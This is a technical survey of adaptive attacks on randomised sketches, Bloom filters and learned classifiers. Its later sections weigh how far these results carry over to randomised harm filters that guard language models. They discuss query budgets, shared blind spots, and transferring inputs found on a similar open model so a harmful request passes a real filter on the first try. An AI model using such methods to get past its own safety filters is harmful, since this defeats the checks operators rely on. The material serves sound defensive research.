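The simplified attack used the same signal in every query, so the norm was always close to √2. A responder built to exploit this could answer √2 every time, be right on nearly every query and reveal nothing. The experiments therefore show how the attack affects ordinary estimators with added noise, but do not test a responder designed for the attacker's queries. The full attack varies the signal to rule out constant answers.

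### Forcing errors from any responder

In October 2026, Cohen and Stemmer replaced the either-or guarantee with actual errors by the responder. The attacker first picks a target error rate below one half, such as 49%. For every fixed matrix with k rows and n > 40k columns, and every accuracy parameter α between 0 and 1, the attack then uses

O(k + α²k² log(2 + α²k))

queries, where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". With probability at least 0.9, it produces a run of consecutive queries, about proportional to k in number, in which at least 49% of the answers are wrong. In the norm-gap task, U exceeds L by a proportion on the order of α. If the responder gives numerical estimates, a wrong answer is one with a relative error of at least a constant multiple of α.

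The theorem holds even if the responder knows the matrix, the attack, the full history of the interaction and the distribution of the next query. The responder also has unlimited computing power, memory and private randomness, and may change its randomised rule after every query. Until it answers, the only thing hidden from it is the next input, which it sees only through the k measurements. The theorem therefore also covers every weaker defender that keeps the same matrix, and no real defender has this much information.

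The proof shows that accurate answers reveal information about the direction in which the sketch confuses noise with signal. The attacker can then shift more of the noise into that direction while keeping the total nearly constant. The norm still reflects the signal, but the sketch shows it less and less clearly, until no rule can separate "small" from "large". The responder can avoid revealing the direction only by answering inaccurately, which is what the attacker wants. Cohen and Stemmer proved that the responder can stay accurate for at most α²k rounds, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

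The responder can try to mislead the attacker with false correlations by letting its answers depend on irrelevant parts of the sketch. This increases the number of queries by at most a logarithmic factor, but it can force the attacker to use many more rounds. If the responder doesn't do this, O(k + α²k²) queries are enough. This faster attack works against a responder that makes the best possible prediction from the sketch and then adds noise to it, rounds it or clips it. At constant accuracy, it takes on the order of log k rounds instead of k log k.

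An error rate near one half is the most any attack can force on the norm-gap task, because a responder that tosses a fair coin is wrong on each query with probability at most one half, whatever the attacker does.

The theorem does not specify which kind of error the attacker can cause. A responder that always answers "large" is wrong on every small input and right on every large one, which already gives an error rate near one half. The equivalent error for a harm filter would be blocking harmless requests, which does not help an attacker who wants to get a harmful request through. Hardt and Woodruff's theorem has the same limitation.

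### Orders of magnitude for k = 1,000

Simple responders fail much sooner than the best ones. CountSketch is a linear sketch that finds the entries making up a large share of an input. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attack on its classic estimator needs only about as many queries as the size of the sketch. The paper also gives an estimator that withstands a number of queries quadratic in that size. Ahmadian and colleagues cite earlier attacks on the standard norm estimators that also need a number of queries proportional to k.

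The table compares the attacks at constant accuracy, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Attack | Queries | For k = 1,000 | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| On standard estimators | k | 1,000 | An input that the standard estimator gets wrong |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | k² | 1,000,000 | Frequent errors, or an input that defeats the optimal estimator |
| Cohen and Stemmer | k² | 1,000,000 | A run of queries with an error rate near one half |
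| Hardt and Woodruff | k¹⁴ | 10⁴² | A distribution on which the responder errs at least a third of the time |

A well-designed responder can therefore raise the number of queries from about a thousand to about a million. If the matrix stays the same, further changes to the responder can raise that number only by constant and logarithmic factors.

Cohen and Stemmer's attack needs fewer queries when the sketch must be more accurate. On the same rough scale, k + α²k² is 11,000 for α = 0.1 and 1,900 for α = 0.03. The errors it forces are also smaller, since α sets the size of error that counts as a failure. At α = 0.03 an attacker needs to learn very little, because a sketch with 1,000 measurements typically has an error of about that size even on ordinary inputs.

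None of these figures is the number of queries at which a particular sketch would fail. Cohen and Stemmer did not try to keep their constants small, and their proof uses at least 1,920k queries in each round of the general attack, or 1.92 million when k = 1,000. The experiments suggest that attacks on ordinary estimators need far fewer queries than the proofs allow. The theorem does establish that, at constant accuracy, doubling the sketch dimension gives the defender about four times as many queries.

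### Counting distinct elements

Similar attacks exist for the number of distinct elements in a stream, such as the different addresses that send traffic through a router. If each coordinate of the input records how often one element occurs, this number is the count of non-zero coordinates. The problem also has a one-bit version, in which the answer must be 0 if the share of non-zero coordinates is below one threshold and 1 if it is above a higher one.

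*A Strong Separation for Adversarially Robust ℓ₀ Estimation for Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave the first general attack on linear sketches that estimate the number of non-zero coordinates. The attack needs about k⁸ queries if the matrix consists of whole numbers, and about k³ over a finite field, a number system with finitely many values. For k = 1,000, these are 10²⁴ and 10⁹ queries. Hardt and Woodruff's proof does not carry over because it requires that doubling an input doubles its norm, and doubling an input does not change how many of its coordinates are non-zero.

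The new proof uses the fact that a small sketch can preserve detailed information about only a limited number of coordinates. In the simplest case, the sketch records k of the n coordinates, chosen secretly at random, and estimates the total number of non-zero coordinates from the share of those k that are non-zero. This works well for inputs chosen in advance. But the answers depend on the recorded coordinates, so repeated queries gradually reveal which ones they are. An attacker can then submit an input that is zero on the recorded coordinates and non-zero everywhere else, and the sketch will estimate a total of zero.

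Later in 2024, Cohen, Nelson and others published an attack that needs only about k² queries. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer, 2025) says this attack works against essentially all linear and composable sketches for counting distinct elements. A sketch is composable if the sketches of two data sets can be merged into a sketch of their union. MinHash, which keeps the smallest values of a random function applied to the elements, is composable but not linear. For this task, at least, the quadratic limit therefore extends beyond sketches that multiply their input by a matrix.

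## How far hidden randomness can be protected

The attacks on linear sketches put an upper limit on how many adaptive queries a fixed matrix can withstand, but they do not show that every randomised structure can be broken. Researchers have proved that several defences work and have shown what extra resources each one needs, usually memory.

Suppose a defender can store 10,000 counters and wants to estimate a sum of squares to within about 10%. An AMS sketch of that accuracy takes on the order of 100 counters, so the defender can keep about 100 independent copies, each with its own secret signs. How many queries these copies can withstand depends on how the defender uses them. The counts below ignore constants and logarithms unless stated otherwise.

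### A fresh copy for each query

The simplest defence updates all 100 copies whenever the data change but uses each copy to answer only one query, so it can answer 100 queries. Each answer reveals something about the signs used to compute it, but the defender never uses those signs again. The signs used for each query are therefore independent of that query, and the ordinary accuracy proof applies.

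In general, m queries need m copies, as Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, point out.

### Sketch switching

*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) describes sketch switching, a method that uses up a copy only when the published answer changes. The algorithm rounds each estimate to a coarse scale, such as the powers of 1.1, and keeps publishing the same value until the active copy's rounded estimate differs from it. It then publishes the new value, retires that copy and switches to the next.

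As long as the answer stays the same, the attacker gets no new information to react to. They could have planned their next updates in advance for this case, so those updates don't depend on the active copy's signs. A change in the answer reveals information only about a copy that the algorithm no longer uses.

With 100 copies, the answer can change 100 times, however many queries come between changes. This is enough for many quantities that only grow. A count that rises in steps of 15% passes a million in fewer than 100 steps. It takes about 145 steps of 10%, so greater accuracy needs more copies.

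The method fails when the answer can change often. If a stream allows deletions, an attacker can insert one item into an empty data set, delete it and repeat. The answer then alternates between zero and one, so 100 updates use up all 100 copies. Most of the guarantees that Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove therefore cover streams with insertions only, or with a limited number of deletions.

"A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms" also gives an alternative called computation paths, which keeps a single copy of the algorithm and makes its failure probability extremely small. Suppose the answer changes at most 100 times during a million updates. There are about 2¹⁴⁶⁸ ways to choose when the changes happen. For a given attacker, the times of the changes and the new values together determine the whole stream. If the failure probability is small enough, the copy will probably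 be accurate on all of these possible streams, including the one that actually occurs. The extra memory is manageable because the memory of many streaming algorithms grows only with the logarithm of one over the failure probability.

### Differential privacy

Hassidim and colleagues keep every copy in use. Each copy produces an estimate, and the algorithm publishes an approximate median of the estimates, chosen at random in a way that satisfies differential privacy. Differential privacy normally protects people whose records are in a database. Here, each "record" is the string of random bits behind one copy, and the method does not protect the data in the stream.

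Let R and R′ be two collections of random strings that differ in only one copy. For any set T of possible outputs, differential privacy requires

Pr[output in T, given R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output in T, given R′] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, replacing one copy barely changes the probability of anything the attacker might see. The attacker's next input therefore cannot depend much on any particular copy. Each copy is accurate with probability at least 90% on a stream chosen independently of its random string. A theorem about differential privacy implies that the share of copies that are accurate on the attacker's stream is very unlikely to fall more than 10ε below 90%. If ε is 0.01, at least 80% of the copies will very likely remain accurate, which is enough for the median to be accurate too.

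The number of answers that can be protected grows with the square of the number of copies. If each answer satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε₀, then Q answers together have a parameter of about √Q × ε₀, not Q × ε₀, because the small leaks partly cancel. A private median can land about 1/ε₀ places away from the true middle, so with c copies, ε₀ must be at least about 1/c, or the chosen value could come from anywhere in the list. Setting ε₀ to about 1/c gives a combined parameter of about √Q / c, which stays below a fixed limit until Q reaches about c².

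The algorithm further reduces privacy loss by computing a new median only when a private test finds that about half the copies disagree with the published answer. Tests that find no such disagreement add nothing to the total privacy loss, however many there are.

| Method | What uses up the protection | What 100 copies allow |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copies | Every query | 100 queries |
| Sketch switching | Every change in the published answer | 100 changes |
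| Private median | Every new median | 10,000 new medians |

The published algorithm has large constants. It adds noise to the number of disagreeing copies, with a scale of 16√(λ ln(1/δ)) / ε, where λ is the number of changes. With δ at one in a million and ε at 0.04, the highest value that still guarantees a majority of accurate copies, the scale is about 1,500√λ. If there were fewer copies than this, the noise could exceed the count itself. By the proof's constants, the private median therefore needs fewer copies than sketch switching only if the answer changes more than about two million times. A real system might need fewer copies than the proof requires, but the table does not guarantee that 100 copies will be enough for 10,000 changes.

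*A Framework for Adversarial Streaming via Differential Privacy and Difference Estimators* (Attias, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) combines the private median with a technique that estimates how much a quantity has changed since an earlier time. The hybrid has the advantages of both.

### Sequential and parallel responders

The private median supports fewer queries than the best attack needs. Each copy needs about 1/α² measurements, so a sketch of dimension k has room for about α²k copies. The number of queries the private median supports is about the square of the number of copies, or (α²k)² = α⁴k². In the example, where k is 10,000 and α is 0.1, that is 10,000 queries, while the best attack needs about k + α²k², or roughly a million.

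A responder can close this gap by keeping a record of earlier queries. Cohen and Stemmer describe such a responder, which withstands about α²k² adaptive queries when k is at least on the order of 1/α⁴. The example just meets this condition, so its 10,000 counters would withstand about a million queries instead of 10,000.

This responder borrows from adaptive data analysis, which studies how many questions an analyst can ask about one data set before the answers stop being true of the wider population. Here the data set is the hidden rows of the matrix, and the population is all the rows the defender might have drawn. An attacker who adapts to the answers is like an analyst who keeps testing hypotheses on the same sample until one fits by chance.

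*Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a mechanism can work. The mechanism divides the sample into blocks, gives each data point a weight, and answers from the weighted average of the first block. Before releasing an answer, it uses private tests to compare each block's prediction with the next block's. If two predictions disagree, it adjusts the weights to bring the predictions closer together and keeps the new weights for later queries. The last block's weights never change, and that block takes part in only a constant number of corrections, so it reveals very little.

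This mechanism needs about √Q/α + 1/α² data points to answer Q questions to within α, while the usual privacy method needs √Q/α². Cohen and Stemmer had asked a month earlier whether a mechanism with this bound existed, because it would remove their condition on k.

The improved guarantee holds only if one responder answers all the queries in sequence. Suppose a company runs the responder on ten servers that share a secret matrix but not their records. Each server starts with the same uncorrected weights, and a correction on one doesn't reach the others. The attacker can combine what all ten reveal about the same rows, and the proof no longer applies because it follows a single sequence of queries and corrections. If the servers shared one record, they would act as a single responder again, but each would have to wait for the others' updates.

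The private median has no such problem if it draws fresh randomness for each query and ignores earlier queries. An answer then has the same distribution whichever server gives it, so the guarantee of about α⁴k² queries still holds. But it covers all ten servers together, so in the example they could answer 10,000 queries in total, not 10,000 each.

Servers need to coordinate even when they use fresh copies. If two servers hold the same 100 copies and both start with the first one, that copy answers two queries and the proof fails. The servers must either share a list of used copies or divide the copies between them in advance.

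It is partly open whether a responder without a record can do better than α⁴k². Cohen and Stemmer show that such a responder can reach α²k² against a broad family of attacks if it has the mean and covariance of the noise in the attacker's queries. A real defender would rarely have that information.

### Limiting how often each element takes part

All these defences limit the total number of queries or changes. For counting distinct elements, *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* instead limits how many queries any one element can appear in. Each query is a set, such as everyone who watched a certain group of videos, and the answer estimates the set's size.

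The paper uses a MinHash sketch, which gives every element a secret random priority and keeps the k lowest priorities in each set. A large set is likely to contain many low priorities, so the highest of the k kept priorities indicates the set's size. An attacker has to find out which elements have low priorities, and learns about an element mainly from queries that include it.

The paper's estimator stays accurate for a number of adaptive queries exponential in k, provided that each element appears in at most about α⁴k² of them. With k = 10,000 and α = 0.1, each element could appear in 10,000 queries. A second version counts each element's appearances and stops using the element when it reaches the limit. Its estimates stay accurate as long as at most a fraction α of a sketch's entries are out of use. In simulations with sets drawn from uniform and Pareto distributions, counting by element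 gave 12- to 100-fold gains.

These gains depend on queries that mostly involve different elements. The known attacks put most elements into a large share of their queries, so a limit per element allows hardly more queries than a limit on the total. Against such an attacker, the tracking version mainly keeps queries about other elements accurate. An honest user whose query consists largely of elements that have reached their limit still gets a poor answer. The tracking version also has to keep its counts in one place, which brings back the problem of parallel servers.

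### Renewing the sketch during the stream

Long streams with insertions and deletions are hardest for the methods that count changes, because the answer may change at every update. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that some robust algorithms for such streams can use memory that grows more slowly than n, the length of the input, which many researchers had believed impossible.

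The algorithm starts additional sketches, with new random choices, while the stream is running, instead of making all its random choices at the start. But a sketch started partway through contains nothing about the earlier updates, and the algorithm has not stored them.

Let z be the input when the new sketch starts and q the sum of all later changes. The algorithm has to estimate

‖z + q‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖q‖² + 2⟨z, q⟩,

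where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries of z, and ⟨z, q⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of z and q. The old sketch gives ‖z‖² and the new one gives ‖q‖², but this leaves out the last term. If z = (3, 0) and q = (0, 4), that term is zero, and 9 + 16 = 25 is the correct total. If q = (4, 0), the true total is 49 and the estimate is still 25.

But a large error reveals something about z, because it can occur only if q points mostly along z or directly away from it. The algorithm uses this to improve v, a guess at the earlier input z that starts at zero. It estimates the total as ‖z − v‖² + ‖v + q‖². In the example with q = (4, 0), the estimate is 29 when v = (1, 0), 37 when v = (2, 0), and exactly 49 when v reaches (3, 0). The algorithm does all of this with sketches of z and v, without storing either in full.

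The old sketch checks each estimate and triggers a correction when the error is too large. With accuracy parameter ε, each correction multiplies the squared distance between v and z by about 1 − ε². If ε = 0.1, about 2,750 corrections reduce that squared distance from 10¹² to 1, however many updates arrive. Because corrections are rare, the number of possible histories is limited, so the computation-paths argument shows that the old sketch stays reliable.

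The new sketch must also answer many queries, so the algorithm repeats the method on shorter and shorter stretches of the stream, arranged in a tree. Each sketch then answers only a modest number of adaptive queries. The total memory is polynomial in 1/ε and log n.

This settles the question about non-linear algorithms that Woodruff and Zhou raise in the introduction to their monograph. A later chapter presents robust algorithms of this kind.

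The original version needed memory on the order of 1/ε⁴. In November 2026, Gribelyuk and colleagues reduced this to 1/ε², partly by keeping the progress of the lower levels of the tree when a higher level makes a correction. They verified the results in the proof checker Lean. At ε = 0.1, this lowers the term from 10,000 to 100. Non-robust algorithms also need memory on the order of 1/ε², so for sums of squares, protection now increases memory only by factors logarithmic in n.

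Estimating other quantities takes more memory. For counting distinct elements, the earlier paper by Gribelyuk and colleagues gives an algorithm whose memory grows as n^(1/C), where the designer chooses C. Its answers are correct only to within a constant factor, which grows with C.

This kind of renewal also limits the algorithm to a single stream. Cohen and Stemmer point out that the algorithm doesn't provide one fixed sketch that separate machines could apply to separate inputs before merging the results.

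### Secret keys and Bloom filters

Cryptography can protect some data structures against as many queries as an attacker could realistically make. The clearest example is the Bloom filter, which stores a set in compressed form and is used to check whether an item belongs to it. The filter always returns yes for items in the set. For any other item, it returns yes with probability at most ε, an error called a false positive.

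In *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, Naor and Yogev (2014) give the example of a spam filter that stores a list of approved senders in a Bloom filter. A spammer can send messages to their own account from various addresses, see which messages the filter marks as spam, and try to use the results to find many more unlisted addresses that will pass.

The paper models this as a game in which the attacker chooses the set, makes t adaptive queries, and then names an item that is neither in the set nor among the queries. The filter is resilient if that item is a false positive with probability at most ε, which is no better than guessing.

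Naor and Yogev's defence scrambles every item with a secret-key permutation before storing it or looking it up. Like a pseudorandom function, the permutation looks random to anyone without the key, so an attacker gains almost no advantage by choosing items carefully. This protects any Bloom filter against any polynomial number of queries, with at most a negligible increase in ε. The defence needs extra memory only for the key, and with the encryption instructions built into most modern processors, the filter runs almost as fast as an unprotected one.

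Hardt and Woodruff's attack defeats cryptographic defences of linear sketches, but membership is easier to protect because it depends only on an item's exact identity, which survives scrambling with a secret key. In a linear sketch, the sketch of two inputs added together must equal the sum of their sketches, and this structure remains whatever the key. Scrambling also preserves the number of distinct items, and Ben-Eliezer and colleagues use a secret key to count them in insertion-only streams with about as much memory as the best non-robust algorithm.

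Naor and Yogev also prove that Bloom filters need cryptography to resist efficient attackers. If one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, did not exist, an efficient attacker could defeat any Bloom filter that saves a meaningful amount of memory. For a filter with m bits of memory, the attack takes on the order of m/ε₀² queries, where ε₀ is the lowest error rate possible with that much memory. A filter for a million items with an error rate of 1% needs about 6.6 million bits, so the attack would take about 66 billion queries. The theorem covers filters that randomise their answers or change their stored data after every query, so noise, including differentially private noise, cannot replace the key.

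A filter for n items can withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power but only t queries, without cryptography, using on the order of n log(1/ε) + t bits. Each extra query it must withstand therefore adds a constant number of bits.

The key only prevents a spammer from predicting which untried addresses will pass. If 1% of unlisted addresses pass, a spammer who tries 10,000 will still find about 100 that work and can keep using them.

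It also does not cover an attacker who can wait for a good opportunity. Tirmazi (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*, studies a stricter test in which the attacker may decline to name an item. A correct guess gains 1/ε and a wrong one loses 1/(1 − ε), so blind guessing gains nothing on average. A resilient filter must keep the expected profit negligible even when the attacker guesses only if the earlier answers look promising. Tirmazi proves that a standard Bloom filter protected by a keyed pseudorandom function fails this test in all practical cases. A different design by Naor and Oved, also using secret keys, passes it.

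Cryptographic protection can work even when the filter contains a trained model. In a learned Bloom filter, a machine-learning model first estimates how likely an item is to belong to the set, so the conventional filter behind it needs less memory or makes fewer errors. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) gives two designs and proves them secure against adaptive attackers if one-way functions exist. The correct answer for each item still depends only on whether it is in the stored set.

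## Checking the theorems' conditions against a harm filter

No theorem about sketches gives the number of queries at which a randomised harm filter fails. The theorems depend on conditions that suit a matrix used to estimate a norm, and a text classifier meets few of them. The attack by Cohen and Stemmer is the best to check because it allows the strongest responder and still forces real errors.

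An attack theorem guarantees that an attacker succeeds if the theorem's conditions hold. If one of them fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the filter may still be unsafe because another attack may work, possibly with fewer queries.

### A fixed linear compression

A map is linear if doubling the input doubles the output, and adding two inputs adds their outputs. Every linear sketch has this property. A harm filter as a whole does not, because two requests written in English cannot be added and the network that scores them applies many non-linear steps. Some of its parts are linear, such as the probe that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which is a weighted sum of numbers inside the guarded model. Ahmadian and colleagues also point out that image classifiers contain significant linear components, particularly in their early layers.

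Linearity lets an attacker add up evidence from different queries. The sketch's estimation error is a weighted sum of the attacker's noise, and the weights are the same for every query drawn from one distribution. In a neural network, the effect of a small change depends on the rest of the input, so what an attacker learns from one text may not apply to another.

However, the weights of a typical network barely change close to a single input. Ahmadian and colleagues note that many attacks on image classifiers are similar to their own, in that they add up small random changes that push the output in the same direction. They ask whether the linear parts of these networks explain the similarity, but leave the question open.

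A harm filter usually meets the requirement that the compression stay fixed, because its trained parameters don't change between updates, even if the system adds noise to the answers.

But the filter has no sketch dimension, and no theorem supports using the width of one of the network's internal layers as k instead. For a layer of 4,096 numbers, that substitution would give a k² of about 17 million queries.

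### Freely chosen real vectors

Cohen and Stemmer's attacker controls 40k + 1 coordinates, or 40,001 when k = 1,000, and can set each one to any real number. The attack relies on redirecting the noise on these coordinates while keeping its total size nearly constant, so that the correct answer still depends on the signal.

An attacker can replace a word in a text but cannot change it by 0.01. Gribelyuk and colleagues extended the attack on norm estimation to whole numbers, so discreteness alone does not rule out an attack. The bigger obstacle is keeping the harm constant while varying everything else, because random changes to the words also change the meaning. Paraphrases preserve the meaning, but they do not give the attacker thousands of independent numbers to adjust finely.

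Filters for images come much closer to meeting the condition. An attacker can change every pixel a little without changing what the picture shows.

### A correct answer the attacker can compute

The attacker knows every number in their own input, so they can calculate its norm. Cohen and Stemmer's attack uses this knowledge to decide when to stop. After each round it counts the wrong answers, and if there are enough, it returns that round as its result.

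Nobody can calculate harm in this way, because the correct answer depends on written rules that the builder can change, and reasonable people disagree about borderline requests. Without a correct answer for every query, an attacker cannot measure the filter's error rate, and the theorem's conclusion has no exact meaning.

The attacker can still learn from the responder's answers, though. Both attacks find the hidden direction by combining those answers with the noise in the attacker's own queries, and this step does not use the correct answers. An attacker who wants one particular harmful request to pass also doesn't need a general definition of harm, because they can recognise whether that request succeeded.

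### Accuracy on the attacker's own queries

For any input chosen in advance, however strange, a randomly drawn sketching matrix is accurate with high probability. This guarantee therefore covers the artificial vectors used in the attacks. Under the theorem, the attacker wins if the responder gets too many of these vectors wrong.

The builders of a harm filter measure its accuracy on real traffic and collections of test prompts. They have no reason to expect the same accuracy on random strings of words, and little reason to want it. For example, a filter could block everything that does not look like an ordinary request. Its errors on nonsense would satisfy the theorem, but they would barely affect honest users and would not let anything harmful through.

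The operator cannot use this option when the probes resemble questions that honest users ask. A filter that blocked all borderline chemistry questions would reveal less about its boundary, but it would also block harmless questions from students. The operator wants accurate answers in that region, and those answers are likely to reveal something about where the boundary lies.

### Failures that must exist because information is missing

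Compression forces errors only when two inputs with different correct answers have the same compressed form. For example, the matrix (1, 1) maps both (0, 0) and (5, −5) to 0, although their norms differ. But its output is enough to decide whether the two numbers add up to more than 3, because that output is their sum.

A harm filter compresses a long text into a single score, which discards nearly all the information in the text. The filter might still make no mistakes, because the correct answer is only one bit and the score could preserve it. But the theorem's reasoning does apply to some designs. For example, a filter that read only the first thousand words of a request would inevitably misjudge some requests, because the same harmless opening can have a harmless or a harmful continuation.

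Trained filters fail in practice without any such proof, as the red teaming by Cunningham and colleagues showed.

Geometry also gives a reason to expect failures on numerical inputs. Shi and colleagues cite work on linear classifiers showing that if random Gaussian noise sometimes causes an error, a much smaller change in the right direction will always cause one. Suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates and the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies. A typical noisy copy lies about 100 standard deviations from the original, while the nearest error lies only about 2.3 standard deviations away. Errors can therefore be close by even when the classifier has lost no information, though this result does not cover text.

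The cause of the errors affects what a defender can calculate. The number of measurements in a sketch limits how well any responder can do, whereas a trained filter's errors depend on the data and the training, and no formula gives their number or location.

### Every answer seen, at no penalty

The theorems assume that the attacker can send every query and see every answer. They don't account for suspended accounts, delays or an operator who notices a pattern. At constant accuracy and k = 1,000, Cohen and Stemmer's attack needs on the order of a million queries, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the same fixed matrix must process all of them.

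The price of queries may not be much of an obstacle. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* assumes $0.0001 per query, so a million queries would cost $100, although that was the price for predictions from simple models. The operator has more control over who may send that many queries and whether anyone examines them. Users may also be unable to tell whether the filter blocked a request or the guarded model refused it, which makes the filter's answers harder to determine.

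In other respects, a real attacker may start with more information than the theorems assume. The theorems' attacker starts with no knowledge of the matrix, but someone attacking a harm filter may have an open model trained on similar data, a published description of the filter's rules, or a collection of prompts that got past earlier filters.

### What carries over

Therefore, none of the sketch theorems applies directly to a harm filter, and their query counts do not carry over. But two of the ideas behind the theorems do not depend on matrices or norms.

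Ordinary accuracy proofs and tests assume that the inputs do not depend on the system's hidden choices. This assumption fails as soon as someone uses earlier answers to choose later queries. A filter might block 99% of a fixed list of harmful prompts but do much worse on prompts that an attacker chose by watching its answers. Testing on a fixed list cannot rule this out, however long the list is.

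The other idea is that accurate answers can guide an attacker's search. A useful filter's answers depend on the text, so they carry information about which texts it blocks. For linear sketches, the theorems give a minimum for how much of that information is useful. No comparable minimum exists for text filters in general, so an attacker may need far more or far fewer queries than the theorems suggest.

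### Shared blind spots

Sketches and filters differ most in the source of their errors. A sketch errs because of its random draw. For any input chosen in advance, most draws of the secret signs give an accurate estimate, and the draws that fail generally differ from one input to another, which is why taking the median of many copies helps.

Trained filters' errors need not be independent. Suppose each of eleven filters wrongly allows 10% of harmful texts, and the system follows the majority. If the filters err independently on every text, the majority allows a harmful text only about 0.03% of the time. If all eleven allow the same 10%, the majority also allows 10%, just as a single filter would.

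Image classifiers often share their errors. Shi and colleagues explain that an alteration designed to fool one classifier is likely to fool another trained separately. They also cite an argument that such alterations exploit patterns that really help with classification. If so, we would expect separate models to learn the same patterns and fail on the same alterations.

Harm filters may have even more in common, because a company may build its filters from the same language model and train them on examples based on the same written rules. If those rules omit some kind of harm, retraining with a different random seed is unlikely to fix the problem.

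Adding noise does not remove a shared blind spot either. In the earlier example, the noise is at most 0.1 either way and the threshold is 0.5. A harmful text that scores 0.2 never totals more than 0.3, so the filter allows it on every draw. Keeping the noise secret does not help, because the attacker does not need to know it.

The attack counts for sketches are the number of queries an attacker needs to learn the sketch's secret randomness. If every random version of a harm filter misses the same harmful text, an attacker doesn't need to learn the secret. They may be able to find such a text using a similar model of their own and then get it past the real filter on the first try.

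The defences lose their guarantees for the same reason. The private median, for example, needs most of its copies to be accurate on any input chosen in advance. If every copy misclassifies a text, differential privacy cannot correct the error.

Shi and colleagues assign classes at random to try to avoid shared errors, and they formally rule out such errors with a security assumption. The assumption is that, with N classes, no permitted alteration fools a randomly drawn classifier with probability above 1 − 1/Nᶜ, for any positive c, once N is large enough. They do not prove this, but they tested it on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using two known attacks. The builder of a two-class harm filter would have to vary something else, such as the training data or the underlying model, and measure how often the resulting filters fail together.

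### Noise added to a prediction from a fixed compression

Cohen and Stemmer discuss how their results might apply to machine learning. They consider a predictor that receives its input through a linear compression. The builder may refit the predictor whenever the queries change, but the compression stays fixed.

The less demanding of the two attacks described earlier defeats noise, rounding or clipping applied to the best possible prediction. This works because, for the attack's Gaussian queries, the prediction depends on only one number, the best estimate of the signal from the sketch, and none of these defences uses any other information from the sketch.

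When the attacker combines the answers with the noise in the queries, everything except the hidden direction averages out. Each successful round multiplies the uncertainty about the signal by at least a fixed factor, so the attack needs few rounds.

Noise can still provably delay the attack. A responder that knows the mean and covariance of the attacker's noise reaches its limit of about α²k² queries by adding noise to its best linear estimate. This noise hides the part of the error that depends on the matrix while keeping the answer within the allowed error.

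These proofs concern norm estimation from a fixed matrix, and their application to neural networks is a suggestion. Cohen and Stemmer describe their setting as an idealised version of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model, including LoRA, which trains small additions to a network and leaves the rest unchanged. The comparison holds only if the trained part comes after the fixed compression.

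A harm filter would resemble this setting if its builder responded to each new attack by retraining only the last stage. The retrained stage might handle the known attacks well, but it could not recover information the earlier stages had discarded. Cohen and Stemmer describe their attack as using the accurate predictions to search for inputs on which the fixed representation has lost something essential.

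They leave open when a predictor learned from data, and therefore imperfect, is vulnerable to the more efficient attack, and whether similar attacks can expose what non-linear representations lose. Until someone answers the second question, their results give a reason to distrust noise added only to a filter's output, but they don't establish how many queries it takes before the noise stops helping. They suggest replacing the compression from time to time, but don't prove how much this would help.

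### Learning a classifier from noisy answers

Other theorems apply to classifiers directly, without an analogy with sketches. They concern how many queries someone needs to learn a decision rule when some of the answers are wrong.

The simplest case is the earlier search for a threshold with 1,024 possible positions. Suppose the system now gives the wrong answer with probability ρ, independently each time. Ten bits are enough to identify the position, but each noisy answer supplies less than one bit. According to *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023), the natural target for the number of queries is

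log₂(1,024) / (1 − H(ρ)), where H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This gives 10 queries without noise, about 19 if the system flips 10% of its answers, about 344 if it flips 40%, and about 35,000 if it flips 49%. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proposes the same kind of relation for attacks on language models, with the number of queries inversely proportional to the information in each answer.

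The pattern of the noise matters as well as its amount. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) distinguishes noise that flips every answer with the same probability from noise that increases near the decision boundary. A harm filter that adds noise to its score produces the second kind, because it flips answers only for texts that score close to the threshold.

Learning theorists call the noise from keyed randomness persistent, because repeating a query does not remove it. Even so, *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) shows how to learn decision trees from answers with this noise. In *Learning with Queries Corrupted by Classification Noise*, Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman give a more general method that works when the possible rules and the queries both belong to sufficiently simple classes.

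Persistent noise does not hide such rules because it averages out over different inputs. Suppose a filter would block 60% of the inputs that have a certain feature and 40% of those that don't. If keyed noise flips a tenth of the answers, the rates become 58% and 42%. An attacker who queries enough different inputs can therefore still detect that the feature matters.

The general theorem on noisy answers in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* requires the classifier to answer correctly more than half the time on every input. It also requires a method that can learn the classifier's rule from noise-free answers, which means knowing what family of rules it belongs to.

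A builder can violate the requirement that answers be correct by making the filter's decisions nearly random close to the boundary. The defence that draws a new linear classifier for each query does this, but its answers far from the boundary were still reliable enough to reveal the classifier. The paper concludes that preventing extraction may require giving up some accuracy.

It also shows how much the number of queries depends on the type of classifier. Without added noise, and using only the predicted labels, the researchers copied a kernel support vector machine, a classifier with a curved boundary, in 48 queries. Copying a decision tree for the same census data took 244,188. They give no query bound for deep neural networks, because it is very difficult to work out how much each answer narrows down the possible networks. The theorem therefore gives no figure for a filter built from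 a language model. Even if copying the filter took many queries, getting one harmful input past it could take fewer, as the results of Lowd and Meek show.

### Decision boundaries that are hard to predict

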